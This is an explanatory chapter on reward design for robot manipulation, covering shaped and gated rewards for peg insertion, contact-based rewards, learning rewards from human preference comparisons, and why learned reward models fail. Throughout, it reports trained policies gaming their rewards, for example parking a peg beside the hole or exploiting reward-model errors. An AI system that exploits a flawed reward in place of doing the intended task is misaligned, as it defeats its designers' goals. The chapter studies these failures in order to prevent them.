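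The theorem doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best policy. It holds equally well if Φ is set to plus the distance, which would at first draw the peg away from the hole. Some algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a learner makes the same updates with potential-based shaping as it would without shaping if its initial Q-values came from the potential. The potential acts as a first guess at how good each state is, and it saves time only to the extent that the guess is good. According to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025), well-chosen potentials, such as ones based on the number of moves left to the goal, greatly improved training efficiency in grid worlds. A contact task has many more states and much messier dynamics, so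 the gain there may be smaller.

Straight-line distance is a poor guide for the peg because it scores a position on the table higher than one at the mouth of the hole. The optimum is now correct, but the robot still loses reward at first when it moves back up beside the post, so it could get stuck during learning as before.

A better potential is the negative of the distance the tip still has to travel. From the parking spot, the tip has to move 40 mm up, 20 mm across and 40 mm down. That totals 100 mm, the same distance as from the start. Before any correction at the end, parking earns a total of 0, a failed attempt earns 60 and a seated peg earns 100. But to write this potential, the engineer has to know that the post is there and how tall it is.

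Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistake in the task reward. If the success check measured only the height of the tip, a parked peg would pass, and parking would remain the best policy after shaping.

### Separating alignment from insertion

Many working robot rewards, including the others in this section, give credit for position at each step, so they don't have Ng and colleagues' guarantee. Their designers have to get the geometry right instead.

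Ma and colleagues ran into the parking problem in their own simulator while using the keypoint reward to train a policy to put a hexagonal peg into a hole with 0.1 mm of clearance. When the policy couldn't get the peg in, it placed the peg beside the body of the hole, with the peg's reference point close to its final height. This increased the keypoint reward by reducing the vertical error. They call this reward hacking but don't say how often it happened.

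Their replacement, the decoupled gated reward, measures three errors separately: the horizontal distance from the target (d_xy), the yaw error (d_R) and the vertical distance (d_z). Each goes through a curve of the form

r(d) = 1 / (exp(kd) + b + exp(−kd)),

which peaks at 1/(2 + b) when the error is zero and falls faster for larger k. The reward for a step is then

r = 2.5 r_xy + 2.5 r_R + 2.5 m_xy m_R r_z + stage bonuses − action penalties.

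The multipliers m_xy and m_R are gates, which make a later term count only to the extent that the robot has completed an earlier stage. The horizontal gate is exp(−100 d_xy), with d_xy in metres, so the vertical reward counts in full at perfect alignment, 37% at an error of 10 mm and 14% at 20 mm. The yaw gate is fully open when the yaw error is below 1° and closed otherwise. The stage bonuses add 1 point per step for each of three depths the peg has reached, but only while it is within 2.5 mm of the hole's axis and about 6° of the correct angle. The action penalties are small deductions for large or abrupt commands.

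The table applies these formulas to the invented peg to show what the gate does. It uses Ma and colleagues' settings for the hexagonal task but omits yaw, as they do for round pegs. It also omits bonuses and penalties, and weights the keypoint reward's three curves equally.

| Where the peg is | Keypoint reward per step | Separate terms, no gate | Separate terms with the horizontal gate |
|---|---|---|---|
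| Parked beside the post | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.60 |
| At the mouth of the hole | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Seated | 0.92 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

With the distance split into separate terms, parking still earns more than waiting at the mouth of the hole. Adding the gate reverses this, so a robot that waits at the mouth earns more than one that parks, even if it never gets the peg in. Parking still earns 0.60 per step, mostly because the parked peg is only 20 mm from the hole's axis.

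Ma and colleagues compared the rewards in simulation on the hexagonal task, with three training runs per setting and about 800 rounds in each. When the policy had force readings, training on the keypoint reward left the success rate near zero throughout. Adding a two-stage curriculum, which raised the target by 20 mm for the first half of training and then restored it, brought the success rate to 96.5%. Training on the decoupled reward reached 98.2% without a curriculum. When the policy had no force readings, the success rate was 0% with the keypoint reward alone, 45.9% with the keypoint reward and the curriculum, and 70.8% with the decoupled reward.

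The curriculum's success suggests that training with the keypoint reward had been getting stuck on a poor solution, since the same reward led to good insertions when training started from an easier task. The 1.7-point difference with force readings is too small to mean much over three runs, but the 25-point difference without them is substantial. The experiment changes the separate terms and the horizontal gate together, so it can't show which of them helped.

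On a real arm, with a clearance of 0.02 mm, policies trained with the decoupled reward and force sensing inserted the round and hexagonal pegs in all 20 trials each, the L-shaped peg in 18 and the triangular one in 17. Only policies trained with this reward ran on the real arm, so these trials show that the reward is good enough to use, but not how it compares with the alternatives.

The engineer still has to supply the part's final pose, the direction of insertion and the yaw angles that count as aligned (a hexagon has several). On the real robot, a person guides the arm by hand to calibrate the target pose. The policy can correct some of the position error through touch. When Ma and colleagues shifted the reported position of the hole by up to 3 mm, the policy with force readings succeeded in 38 of 45 trials and the one without them in 31.

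Different parts don't necessarily need different rewards. A single policy trained on the hexagonal task completed 152 of 160 trials with eight other real objects, including plugs, connectors and a gear. However, the formula rewards the robot for lining a part up fully and then pushing it along one axis. If a part has to go in at an angle and then tip upright, the robot would earn less reward for the correct motion.

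### Gates for a sequence of stages

In *Geometry-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Close-Fitting Wearable Insertion*, Tsukakoshi, Miller and colleagues (2026) used gates on a task with a longer sequence. A two-armed robot slides a soft bracelet over a hand, aligning it first on the little-finger side, then on the thumb side, and finishing at the wrist. The bracelet's opening is about 100 by 60 mm and can collapse if a finger catches on it.

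Each of the three stages has a reward term of the form 1 − tanh(D/σ), where D is the relevant distance. The weights are 10 for the little-finger side, 20 for the thumb side and 200 for the wrist. The large wrist weight makes finishing the task the main goal, but it also rewards the robot for pulling the bracelet towards the wrist before the fingers are lined up with the opening. Tsukakoshi and colleagues therefore multiply the wrist term by a gate that depends on all five fingers.

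The gate uses a signed margin, because an ordinary distance to the rim can't tell inside from outside. For each finger, the margin m is the smaller of its height above the bottom of the opening and its height below the top. It is positive when the finger is level with the opening and negative when the finger is too high or too low. The gate is the average over the fingers of

1 / (1 + exp(−m/τ)),

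with τ at 10 mm. A finger level with the edge contributes 0.5, one that is 10 mm inside contributes 0.73, and one that is 30 mm inside contributes 0.95. This is a soft gate, so a small improvement in alignment immediately raises the reward. It also leaks. If all five fingertips are 10 mm outside the band, the robot still gets 27% of a term with a weight of 200. A hard gate, which switches from 0 to 1 at the edge, doesn't pay for near misses, but it gives no hint of which way to move either.

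Another signed distance appears only in the success test. Each finger's base has to pass through the opening, inside the rim, from more than 3 mm in front of its plane to more than 3 mm behind it, and the bracelet has to end within 10 mm of the wrist. The reward's gate checks only height, so a hand lined up in front of the bracelet can open the gate without any finger going through. Because the success test is separate from the reward, this weakness can't inflate the reported results.

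In simulation, Tsukakoshi and colleagues trained three policies for each version of the reward and tested each policy on 50 episodes. On a real robot, they tried each version once in each of 20 poses of a mannequin hand. "Staging" in the table is what they call the curriculum, the progression from little finger to thumb to wrist.

| Reward | Soft bracelet, simulated | Rigid bracelet, simulated | Real robot |
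|---|---|---|---|
| Soft gate and staging | 84.7% | 90.0% | 15 of 20 |
| Hard gate and staging | 76.7% | 81.3% | 12 of 20 |
| Soft gate, no staging | 71.3% | 77.3% | 10 of 20 |
| Staging, no gate | 60.7% | 88.0% | 9 of 20 |
| Neither | 48.0% | 60.0% | 6 of 20 |

With staging in place, adding the soft gate raised success by 24 points on the soft bracelet and by only 2 on the rigid one, likely because moving to the wrist too early does more damage when the opening can collapse. The rigid bracelet's opening was also much larger, at about 250 by 75 mm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softness. For the soft bracelet, the versions ranked in the same order on the real robot as in simulation, although 20 trials are too few to distinguish versions in neighbouring rows.

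With this design, the engineer has to know the right order of stages, which can depend on the hand's pose. In a separate robustness test, policies succeeded 80% of the time when the hand's position varied by up to 7.5 cm, but only 52% of the time when its yaw and pitch varied by up to 15° as well. Tsukakoshi and colleagues explain that turning the hand changes how the little-finger-to-thumb order lines up with the opening. The robot also has to locate the hand and the rim, so they used two cameras and put markers on the bracelet.

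Signed distances can describe whole objects as well as openings. A signed distance function gives the distance from any point to an object's surface, with a negative sign inside the object. Kim and colleagues report that IndustReal, an earlier assembly system, used such functions to reward alignment, which required computer models of the parts and a predefined target.

### Contact events

To avoid needing those models, Kim and colleagues built their reward from contacts, meaning which surfaces touch and in what order. For the peg, a useful contact would be its side touching the inner wall of the hole, which can't happen when the peg is on the table beside the post.

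Their method starts with one real demonstration, recorded with a colour and depth camera. They represent the objects' surfaces in simulation with small spheres and adjust the spheres until replaying the robot's recorded commands moves the simulated block much as the real one moved. They then replay the demonstration again and record which spheres touch. For a block and a box with a hole, this gives three stages: the gripper touches the block, the block touches the box around the hole, and the block touches the hole's inner wall.

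At each stage, the robot receives the two-scale exponential reward, where d is the largest distance between any pair of points that should be touching. Using the largest distance rather than the average prevents the policy from closing some contacts while ignoring others.

Kim and colleagues compared this with an engineered reward for inserting a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. It has a two-scale term for horizontal alignment and another for depth, with a soft gate that activates the depth term when horizontal error falls to around 30 mm. The reward adds 50 points when the block is within 10 mm of the hole's centre and has dropped to the target height. That tolerance is far looser than the hole's 2 mm clearance, so the bonus relies on the simulated walls to keep a misaligned block out.

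They ran 20 real-robot trials in each of four conditions and counted the successful insertions. The same policy picked up and aligned the block in every trial.

| Reward | Contact surfaces adjusted to the demonstration | Initial contact surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Contact events | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Engineered | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The contact reward did badly with the initial surfaces, probably because it directed the block towards misplaced points. Even after adjustment, the simulated block was on average 9.1 mm from where the real one had been, down from 13.1 mm.

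Kim and colleagues conclude that both the contact reward and the adjusted surfaces are essential. The evidence for adjusting the surfaces is strong when the reward depends on contacts, with 16 successes against 4 without the adjustment. The evidence for preferring contacts to the engineered formula is weaker, because a gap as large as 16 against 10 would occur about one time in ten if the two rewards were equally good. The results also cover only one task, and they depend on more than the reward, since a separate camera-based model learned to imitate each simulated policy before running on the robot.

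The engineered reward requires someone to enter the hole's position, the height of the seated block, the size and scale of every term, and the success threshold. The contact reward replaces the position and height with a demonstration, but it still needs distance scales, penalty weights, and a simulator with reasonably accurate contacts.

The reward also copies the demonstrator's choice of contacts. Its second stage rewards the block for touching the box around the hole because the block did so in the recording. An operator who would prefer the robot not to scrape the rim can express that in this reward only by recording a better demonstration.

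## Learning a reward from operators' comparisons

Operators often find it easier to judge an attempt than to demonstrate a better one. In preference learning, the operator watches two recorded attempts and picks the better one. Each choice is a preference label, and enough labels can train a reward model without anyone having to demonstrate a clean insertion or write a formula for it.

### The training loop

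*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* built on earlier work with simpler problems and extended this approach to neural networks and simulated robots with many joints. Its procedure is a loop:

1. Run the current policy and record what the robot does.
2. Cut the recordings into short clips and choose pairs of clips.
3. Show each pair to a person, who picks one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
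4. Fit the reward model to all the labels collected so far.
5. Train the policy to increase the return that the reward model predicts.
6. Repeat with the new policy.

The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. The researchers found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them. For the simulated robots, comparisons also worked better than scores when a program supplied both without error, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much between clips.

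Operators need to keep comparing new clips as the policy trains. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task, because the policy later reached situations that the early clips didn't show. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

### Turning labels into a reward

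The reward model gives a number for each step of a clip. Let R_A and R_B be the sums of those numbers over clips A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two sums into a probability that the person prefers A:

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

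Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the answer the person actually gave:

loss = −Σ [y ln P(A preferred) + (1 − y) ln P(B preferred)]

The sum runs over all labelled pairs, and y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie.

| Lead of clip A in summed reward | Predicted chance that the person prefers A | Loss if they choose A | Loss if they choose B |
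|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Suppose an early reward model gives a total of 4 to a clip of the peg parked beside the post and 3 to a clip of the peg waiting at the mouth of the hole. It predicts that the operator will choose the parked peg with probability 0.73. If the operator chooses the waiting peg instead, the loss is 1.31, and the next update lowers the total for parking and raises the total for waiting. Surprising answers change the model most because the loss is steeper for them. Its slope is 0.73 here, but would have been 0.27 if the operator had chosen the parked peg.

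The label covers the whole clip, so it doesn't identify which step the operator disliked. The model has to infer the step from many pairs of clips, and it can learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good behaviour.

People sometimes press the wrong button when comparing two clips. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allows for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. A mistaken label can then add at most about 3 to the loss, however much the clips' predicted rewards differ.

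On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human labels per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Human labels were between 50% and 100% as efficient as labels computed from the true reward, except on a four-legged robot, where they did better. The instructions for that task asked people to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be useful shaping. A one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips from 900 labels, which took the researchers less than an hour to provide.

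The benchmark's original rewards for these tasks penalized large motor torques. The researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. Contact force in peg insertion is similarly hard to see. An operator can see that the peg scraped the rim, but may not be able to tell a light scrape from a damaging one unless the display also shows the force readings.

### Reusing stored experience

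The 2017 experiments used on-policy algorithms, which learn from new experience and then discard it. These algorithms work well with a reward that keeps changing, but they need a lot of robot time. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from them repeatedly.

Stored rewards become outdated when the reward model changes, because each step in the buffer keeps the reward that the model gave at the time. If an early model gave the parked peg 0.8 a step and the latest one gives it 0.1, the buffer would hold both values for the same behaviour, and the critic would learn from both. Lee and colleagues therefore recompute every reward in the buffer each time they update the reward model. This takes some computation but no extra labels or robot time. It significantly improved performance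 on a simulated four-legged robot.

An untrained robot mostly twitches, which gives an operator little basis for preferring one clip to another. *PEBBLE* therefore has the robot explore for 10,000 steps before the operator labels anything. During this phase, the reward grows with the distance between the robot's current state and similar states already in the buffer. The first clips the operator sees then show a wider range of behaviour.

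With 1,400 labels, this method matched SAC trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A PPO-based version of the 2017 method, given at least as many labels, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. The new method also matched SAC on six simulated manipulation tasks. But a program supplied these labels, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. An operator is less consistent and, as discussed below, may not compare summed rewards.

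There is less evidence from human labels in *PEBBLE*. A simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-built reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human labels, a walker trained from preferences used both legs. This is a good example of comparisons correcting a shortcut, but the researchers gave the labels themselves and knew exactly which fault they were looking for.

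### Choosing which clips to show

A choice between two clips provides at most one bit of information, and much less if the answer was predictable. The training program can therefore save the operator's time by carefully selecting which clips to compare.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trains three reward models on different samples of the labels. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows operators the ones on which the models disagree most. In some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs whose predicted preference was closest to 50:50. Both methods beat random choice on the four-legged robot, but neither helped on two easier tasks.

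A prediction of 50:50 can mean two things. Suppose every plausible reward model gives a probability of 0.5 for one pair, perhaps because the clips are almost identical. For another pair, half of the models give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The average is 0.5 both times, but only the second answer would show which models are wrong. Information gain separates the two cases:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

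H is entropy, the uncertainty of an answer in bits. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the first pair and 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for the second.

Computing this gain requires many plausible reward models, and training them separately is slow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) avoids most of that training. Its reward network has several thousand parameters but can vary in only 200 directions, chosen from the path the parameters took during a short initial training run. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, keeps a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty in those directions and updates both from the newest label alone. The program can then draw as many plausible models as the calculation requires.

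Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with 60 labels each, again supplied by a program. The method ran about five times faster than training five separate networks, and its reward models predicted new preferences at least as well as those of four other methods. Better questions improved the predictions in these tests but did not clearly improve the robot's behaviour, since policies trained on these reward models performed about as well as policies trained on the others.

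The filter assumes a single annotator. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted those labels well. A workshop with several operators would need either to agree on a labeling standard or to train a separate model for each operator.

### The missing zero point

Comparisons reveal differences in reward between clips, so they can't determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises the total reward of two n-step clips by the same amount, cn, so the predicted preference stays the same.

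Suppose the model gives −1 for each step the peg waits at the mouth of the hole and 0 for each step of a smooth descent, which takes 20 steps. The episode ends when the peg is seated or after 100 steps.

| Behaviour | Return as fitted | Return with 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for 100 steps | −100 | 100 |
| Descends at once, ending after 20 steps | 0 | 40 |

Two versions of a learned reward may differ only by a positive constant added at every step. Both versions score a 20-step clip of the descent 20 points higher than a 20-step clip of waiting, so an operator's comparison of those clips can't distinguish them. Yet insertion is the better choice without the constant, while waiting is better with it, because the robot keeps collecting the constant until insertion ends the episode. A negative constant instead favors ending the episode early. If dropping the peg also ended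 the episode, a robot that lost points at every step might do best by dropping it immediately.

Adding a constant to the learned reward does no harm when every episode has the same length, as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. The simulated robots in that work were originally reset when they fell over. The researchers replaced that rule with a penalty because, they wrote, ending an episode early reveals information about the task that should come from the human labels.

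Another solution is to continue the recording after the task ends, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) do in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. They add steps in which nothing happens and the true reward is zero. Some clips then include these steps, which gives the model evidence about where zero is on the reward scale. In small simulated grid worlds, this greatly improved policies trained on the fitted reward but didn't remove the bias completely.

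The comparisons also determine the reward's scale only loosely. Doubling every reward turns a predicted preference of 73% into 88%, so the fitted scale partly reflects how consistent the operator was. If the model can match every label, larger rewards always reduce the loss, and their final size depends on the settings of the fitting procedure. The scale doesn't matter when the learned reward is used alone, since doubling it doesn't change which policy is best. But when an engineer adds the learned reward to a distance term in millimetres, its scale determines which term dominates.

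### Whether people judge reward or regret

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. In one of their examples, the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start from the same place and last two steps, but the robot moves towards the goal in the first and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the formula predicts a 50:50 split, although most people would prefer the first.

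Regret, the return that a clip's actions lose compared with the best possible actions, captures that preference. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and two more are needed to undo them.

The corresponding quantity for a single action is the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the expected return from state s if the robot acts optimally, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse action. The regret of a clip is the negative of the sum of its advantages.

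If operators judge by regret, their labels follow the same formula with advantages in place of rewards. The fitting procedure is the same in either case, so the function it returns as a reward approximates the advantage.

Suppose the operator's reward for the peg is −1 per step until it is seated, with no discounting. A step spent parked or waiting at the mouth of the hole has an advantage of −1. Each step along the shortest route, including the climb from the table, has an advantage of 0, as does each step after the peg is seated. The fitted function measures how many steps an action wastes, not how good a position is. An engineer who read it as a map of good positions would wrongly conclude that a peg climbing from the table is in as good a position as one in the hole.

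Used alone, an exact advantage function works well as a reward. Averaged over possible next states s′, it equals r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the operator's reward r plus potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. The same policies are therefore optimal under both rewards. The robot doesn't need to plan ahead, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest advantage.

An engineer can add a learned advantage to a distance term. If the operator judged with the same discount factor γ that the training algorithm uses, the shaping part of the advantage cancels over an episode, and the combination has the same best policies as the distance term plus the operator's reward. If the operator judged without discounting and the algorithm uses a γ of 0.99, some of the shaping remains and can change which policy is best. The remainder doesn't change the best policy when an exact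 advantage is used alone, because the best action still scores 0.

A fitted advantage function contains errors, so the best action may score slightly above 0 in some states and slightly below 0 in others. If a robot can return to the same state with a net gain, it can repeat the loop forever and has an incentive never to finish. If every such loop loses points, it has an incentive to end the episode as soon as possible. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues found that the sign of the best loop's net score strongly predicted whether using the fitted function as a reward helped or hurt. The runs used small grid worlds and labels generated from regret, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure the size of its effect on a real robot.

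The evidence that people judge by regret comes largely from an earlier dataset of human preferences, which the regret model fitted better. Knox and colleagues accept that the regret model doesn't describe every human preference. The two accounts agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, and the outcome doesn't depend on chance. Showing operators whole insertions from a fixed starting position would therefore avoid much of the problem, although they could label fewer pairs per hour.

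### Separate labels for separate criteria

An operator may have to choose between a fast insertion that scrapes the rim and a slow, clean one. If the operator favours speed on some days and care on others, the labels partly cancel out, and the model learns little about either. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ask for a separate answer on each criterion.

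The annotator watches two complete recordings side by side and, for each criterion, such as speed or smoothness, chooses the better one or calls them equal. The reward model is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text. It receives a recording and the name of a criterion and returns a score for that criterion. The loss is the usual cross-entropy, summed over the criteria.

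Torne and colleagues train a policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into the instruction rather than combined into one reward. The operator then asks for high scores to get good behaviour. The researchers ran 20 real-robot trials per task and method to compare this approach with policies trained the same way from a single overall preference.

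| Training signal | Setting a table | Plating toast | Folding shorts | Cube into chosen bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| One overall preference, same number of video pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more video pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Imitation, with successful attempts added | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |

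The third row controls for the number of labels. For the toast task, annotators gave 1,492 overall preferences, compared with about 1,477 separate answers on 295 pairs, and the separate answers still gave far better results. The cube task favours separate criteria by design, because the policy can't learn from an overall preference which of three bowls the operator wants this time. Without that task, separate criteria still average 73%, compared with 39% for the larger set of overall preferences.

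Collecting separate answers was also about 1.85 times faster per label, because one viewing yields several labels. At that rate, judging a pair on five criteria takes about 2.7 times as long as judging it once.

There is less evidence for making the criteria "freeform" than for separating them. Torne and colleagues say the criteria were fixed in advance for three of the four real tasks. Annotators wrote their own only for the toast task, producing 41 different labels that fell into six topics.

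It is also unclear how much of the gain would remain in an ordinary reward. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, the success rate was 84% with separate criteria and 79% with the larger set of overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. When the researchers averaged the separate scores into one number and used it to weight the imitation, success fell to 18%. This isn't a fair test of a weighted sum, because they also changed the training method, but a hybrid reward needs some such sum.

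### Selecting from proposed rewards

A reward model that starts with no knowledge of the task needs hundreds of labels or more. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used only 100 comparisons by having a vision-language model propose the rewards and using a person's judgements to select among them.

The researchers worked with a humanoid robot on three tasks: packing a box, inserting a bottle into a cup carrier, and passing a plate from one hand to the other. One expert compared 100 pairs of recordings, drawn from human-controlled attempts and the robot's early policy. For each of the roughly 200 recordings, GPT-5.5 proposed 12 sequences of scores from 0 to 100, following a written list of milestones and of failures that set a score to zero. The researchers chose one sequence per recording so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's choices as possible. They then trained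 a smaller model to reproduce the chosen scores and used it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues used Gemini Robotics On-Device as their robot policy, a Google DeepMind model that outside users can train only by submitting examples. They therefore turned the reward into labels on short stretches of behaviour. A stretch counted as positive if its reward over the next 1.8 seconds was in the top 30% among stretches that began in similar-looking situations. This is a rough estimate of advantage, measured against other recorded attempts instead of the best possible action. They trained the policy on both positive and non-positive stretches, then prompted it for positive behaviour.

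After two rounds of 100 attempts per task, success rose from 93% to 100% on the box, from 70% to 98% on the bottle and from 53% to 96% on the plate. Training and evaluation used the same five to ten starting layouts per task, so these results are weak evidence of performance on new layouts. Success also depended heavily on the choice of policy, as an openly available policy with the same reward model reached only 30% on the plate.

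These results show that the complete system works, but not how much the 100 comparisons contributed, because Chen and colleagues report no version without them. The comparisons also constrain the selection only weakly. Each recording appears in about one pair, so the selection step has 144 combinations of proposed scores to choose from for each pair, and some may match the expert's choice by luck. The expert's choices also can't add anything that the proposals lack. For example, if none of the 12 sequences lowers the score for a hard scrape against the rim, selecting among them can't produce a reward that does.

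## Where learned reward models fail

A reward model can match the operator's preferences on nearly every pair of clips and still produce a bad policy. Its average accuracy is a poor measure of its worst errors, and training tends to steer the policy toward those errors.

### Why training finds the errors

A reward model's score for a behaviour is the operator's real valuation plus an error. An accuracy test averages over previously recorded clips, so a rare error hardly changes the result. But training searches for the behaviour with the highest score, and a behaviour can score very highly either because it is good or because the model greatly overrates it.

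Suppose a clean insertion is worth 10 points to the operator and the model scores it correctly. Every useless behaviour is worth 0, but the model scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 3 points. The model will rank the insertion above a randomly chosen useless behaviour 99.96% of the time. But the result of training depends on how many useless behaviours the search covers.

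| Useless behaviours tried | Average score of the highest-scoring one | Chance that at least one outscores the insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 9.7 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 11.6 | 99% |

Every row uses the same reward model. Real errors aren't independent as they are here, which probably makes the problem worse. A neural network tends to make similar errors on similar behaviours, so a policy that improves in small steps can follow a gradually rising error instead of having to find it by chance.

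The standard defence is to keep collecting labels during training, so that the operator can mark down any new behaviour that exploits an error in the reward model. This works only if the clips show the fault, the operator notices it, and the labels contain enough information for the model to learn what was wrong.

### Features that accompany success

If the peg is only slightly longer than the hole is deep, the gripper ends up just above the post whenever it seats the peg. A reward model could then fit every label by scoring only the gripper's position. A policy trained on that reward could drop the peg and rest the empty gripper on top of the post.

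Causal confusion occurs when a reward model relies on a feature that accompanied the preferred behaviour but wasn't the reason for the preference. Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that reward models could predict held-out preferences with very little error and still train poor policies. The held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs, so they contained the same coincidental correlations, but the policies reached situations where those correlations no longer held.

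Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a test in which colour coincides with size during training. A simulated arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. The larger cube is always red in the training pairs for picking and pulling, and always blue in those for placing and pushing. The test pairs swap the colours. A standard reward model trained on picking alone got 98% of held-out pairs right with the original colours and 54% after the swap, barely better than chance.

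Their method, ReCouPLe, asks for a short reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A trainable network turns each recording into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is the dot product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a part perpendicular to it, which divides the reward in two:

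r = r_reason + r_rest, where r_reason = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / (ψ·ψ).

The loss has three terms:

- The reason term is the usual cross-entropy on the labels, computed from r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the choice.
- The consistency term is (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))², which penalises the model if anything other than the reason separates the two clips. A milder version asks only that the difference in r_reason be the larger one.
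- The ratio term penalises the model when r_reason exceeds a set share of the total, which stops it from pushing the whole reward into that component.

Removing the consistency term lowered average accuracy after the colour swap from 87% to 73% in the experiment with two tasks.

The network can't learn from a sentence alone what "larger" looks like. If every pair in a single task showed a large red cube, colour would fit the reason as well as size. ReCouPLe avoids this by using the same reason in several tasks with opposite colours, so that only size fits it in all of them. An operator with one task might therefore have to vary the misleading feature deliberately, for example by including clips in which an empty gripper sits above the post.

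The table gives accuracy after the colour swap, using the strict version of the consistency term. "State" means the network received positions and other measurements, and "images" means it received camera pictures.

| Test | Labels, one task at a time | Labels, all tasks together | Labels and reasons, all tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, trained on two tasks, state | 54.0% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
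| Average over four tasks, state | 80.6% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Picking, trained on two tasks, images | 16.7% | 16.7% | 70.7% |
| Average over four tasks, images | 32.3% | 70.5% | 98.5% |

Hwang and colleagues report reward accuracy up to 1.5 times as high with reasons as without. That matches the first row (82% against 54%), but the 54% comes from a model trained on only one task. Compared with a model trained on the same two tasks without reasons, accuracy is 1.37 times as high, and averaged over four tasks the gain almost disappears. With images, the gain is much larger than 1.5 times. The standard model's accuracy there, 16.7%, is far below chance, which means it relied mostly on colour and so chose the wrong cube.

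The other headline result, a doubling of policy performance, comes from a task left out of the reward model's training. The model was trained on pushing, pushing around a wall, and picking and placing over a wall, then tested on picking and placing with no wall. Reward accuracy on this new task rose from 55% to 66% with the strict version and to 63% with the milder one. Averaged over three training runs, both versions also produced better policies than the baselines. The baseline reward, at 55%, was not much better than guessing, so doubling the success rate is less impressive than it sounds.

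Not every label needs a reason. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, accuracy on picking after the swap was still 78%. Using sixteen phrasings of the same reason raised that accuracy from 82% to 87%. However, a program supplied all the labels and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct. Operators may misreport why they preferred something, and the strict consistency term would then suppress the feature they cared about. All the experiments were in simulation, and the policies learned from fixed sets of recordings, which gave them less opportunity to find errors in the learned reward than they would have had through trial and error.

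### Aspects of the task that the labels miss

A reward model may also have too little information about something the operator cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied this in robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. People can attend to only a few things at once, so someone showing a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen may keep it well away from the stove but pay no attention to how close the blade comes to a person.

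The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the stove and distance to the person, and the robot infers the weights from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations come close to the person about half the time, the robot may become wrongly confident that this distance doesn't matter.

A few comparisons may not correct this, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the true weight is 1 and each answer acts like a measurement of it with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, ten answers move the estimate to only about 0.09 on average. If its initial standard deviation is 1 instead, the same answers move the estimate to about 0.91.

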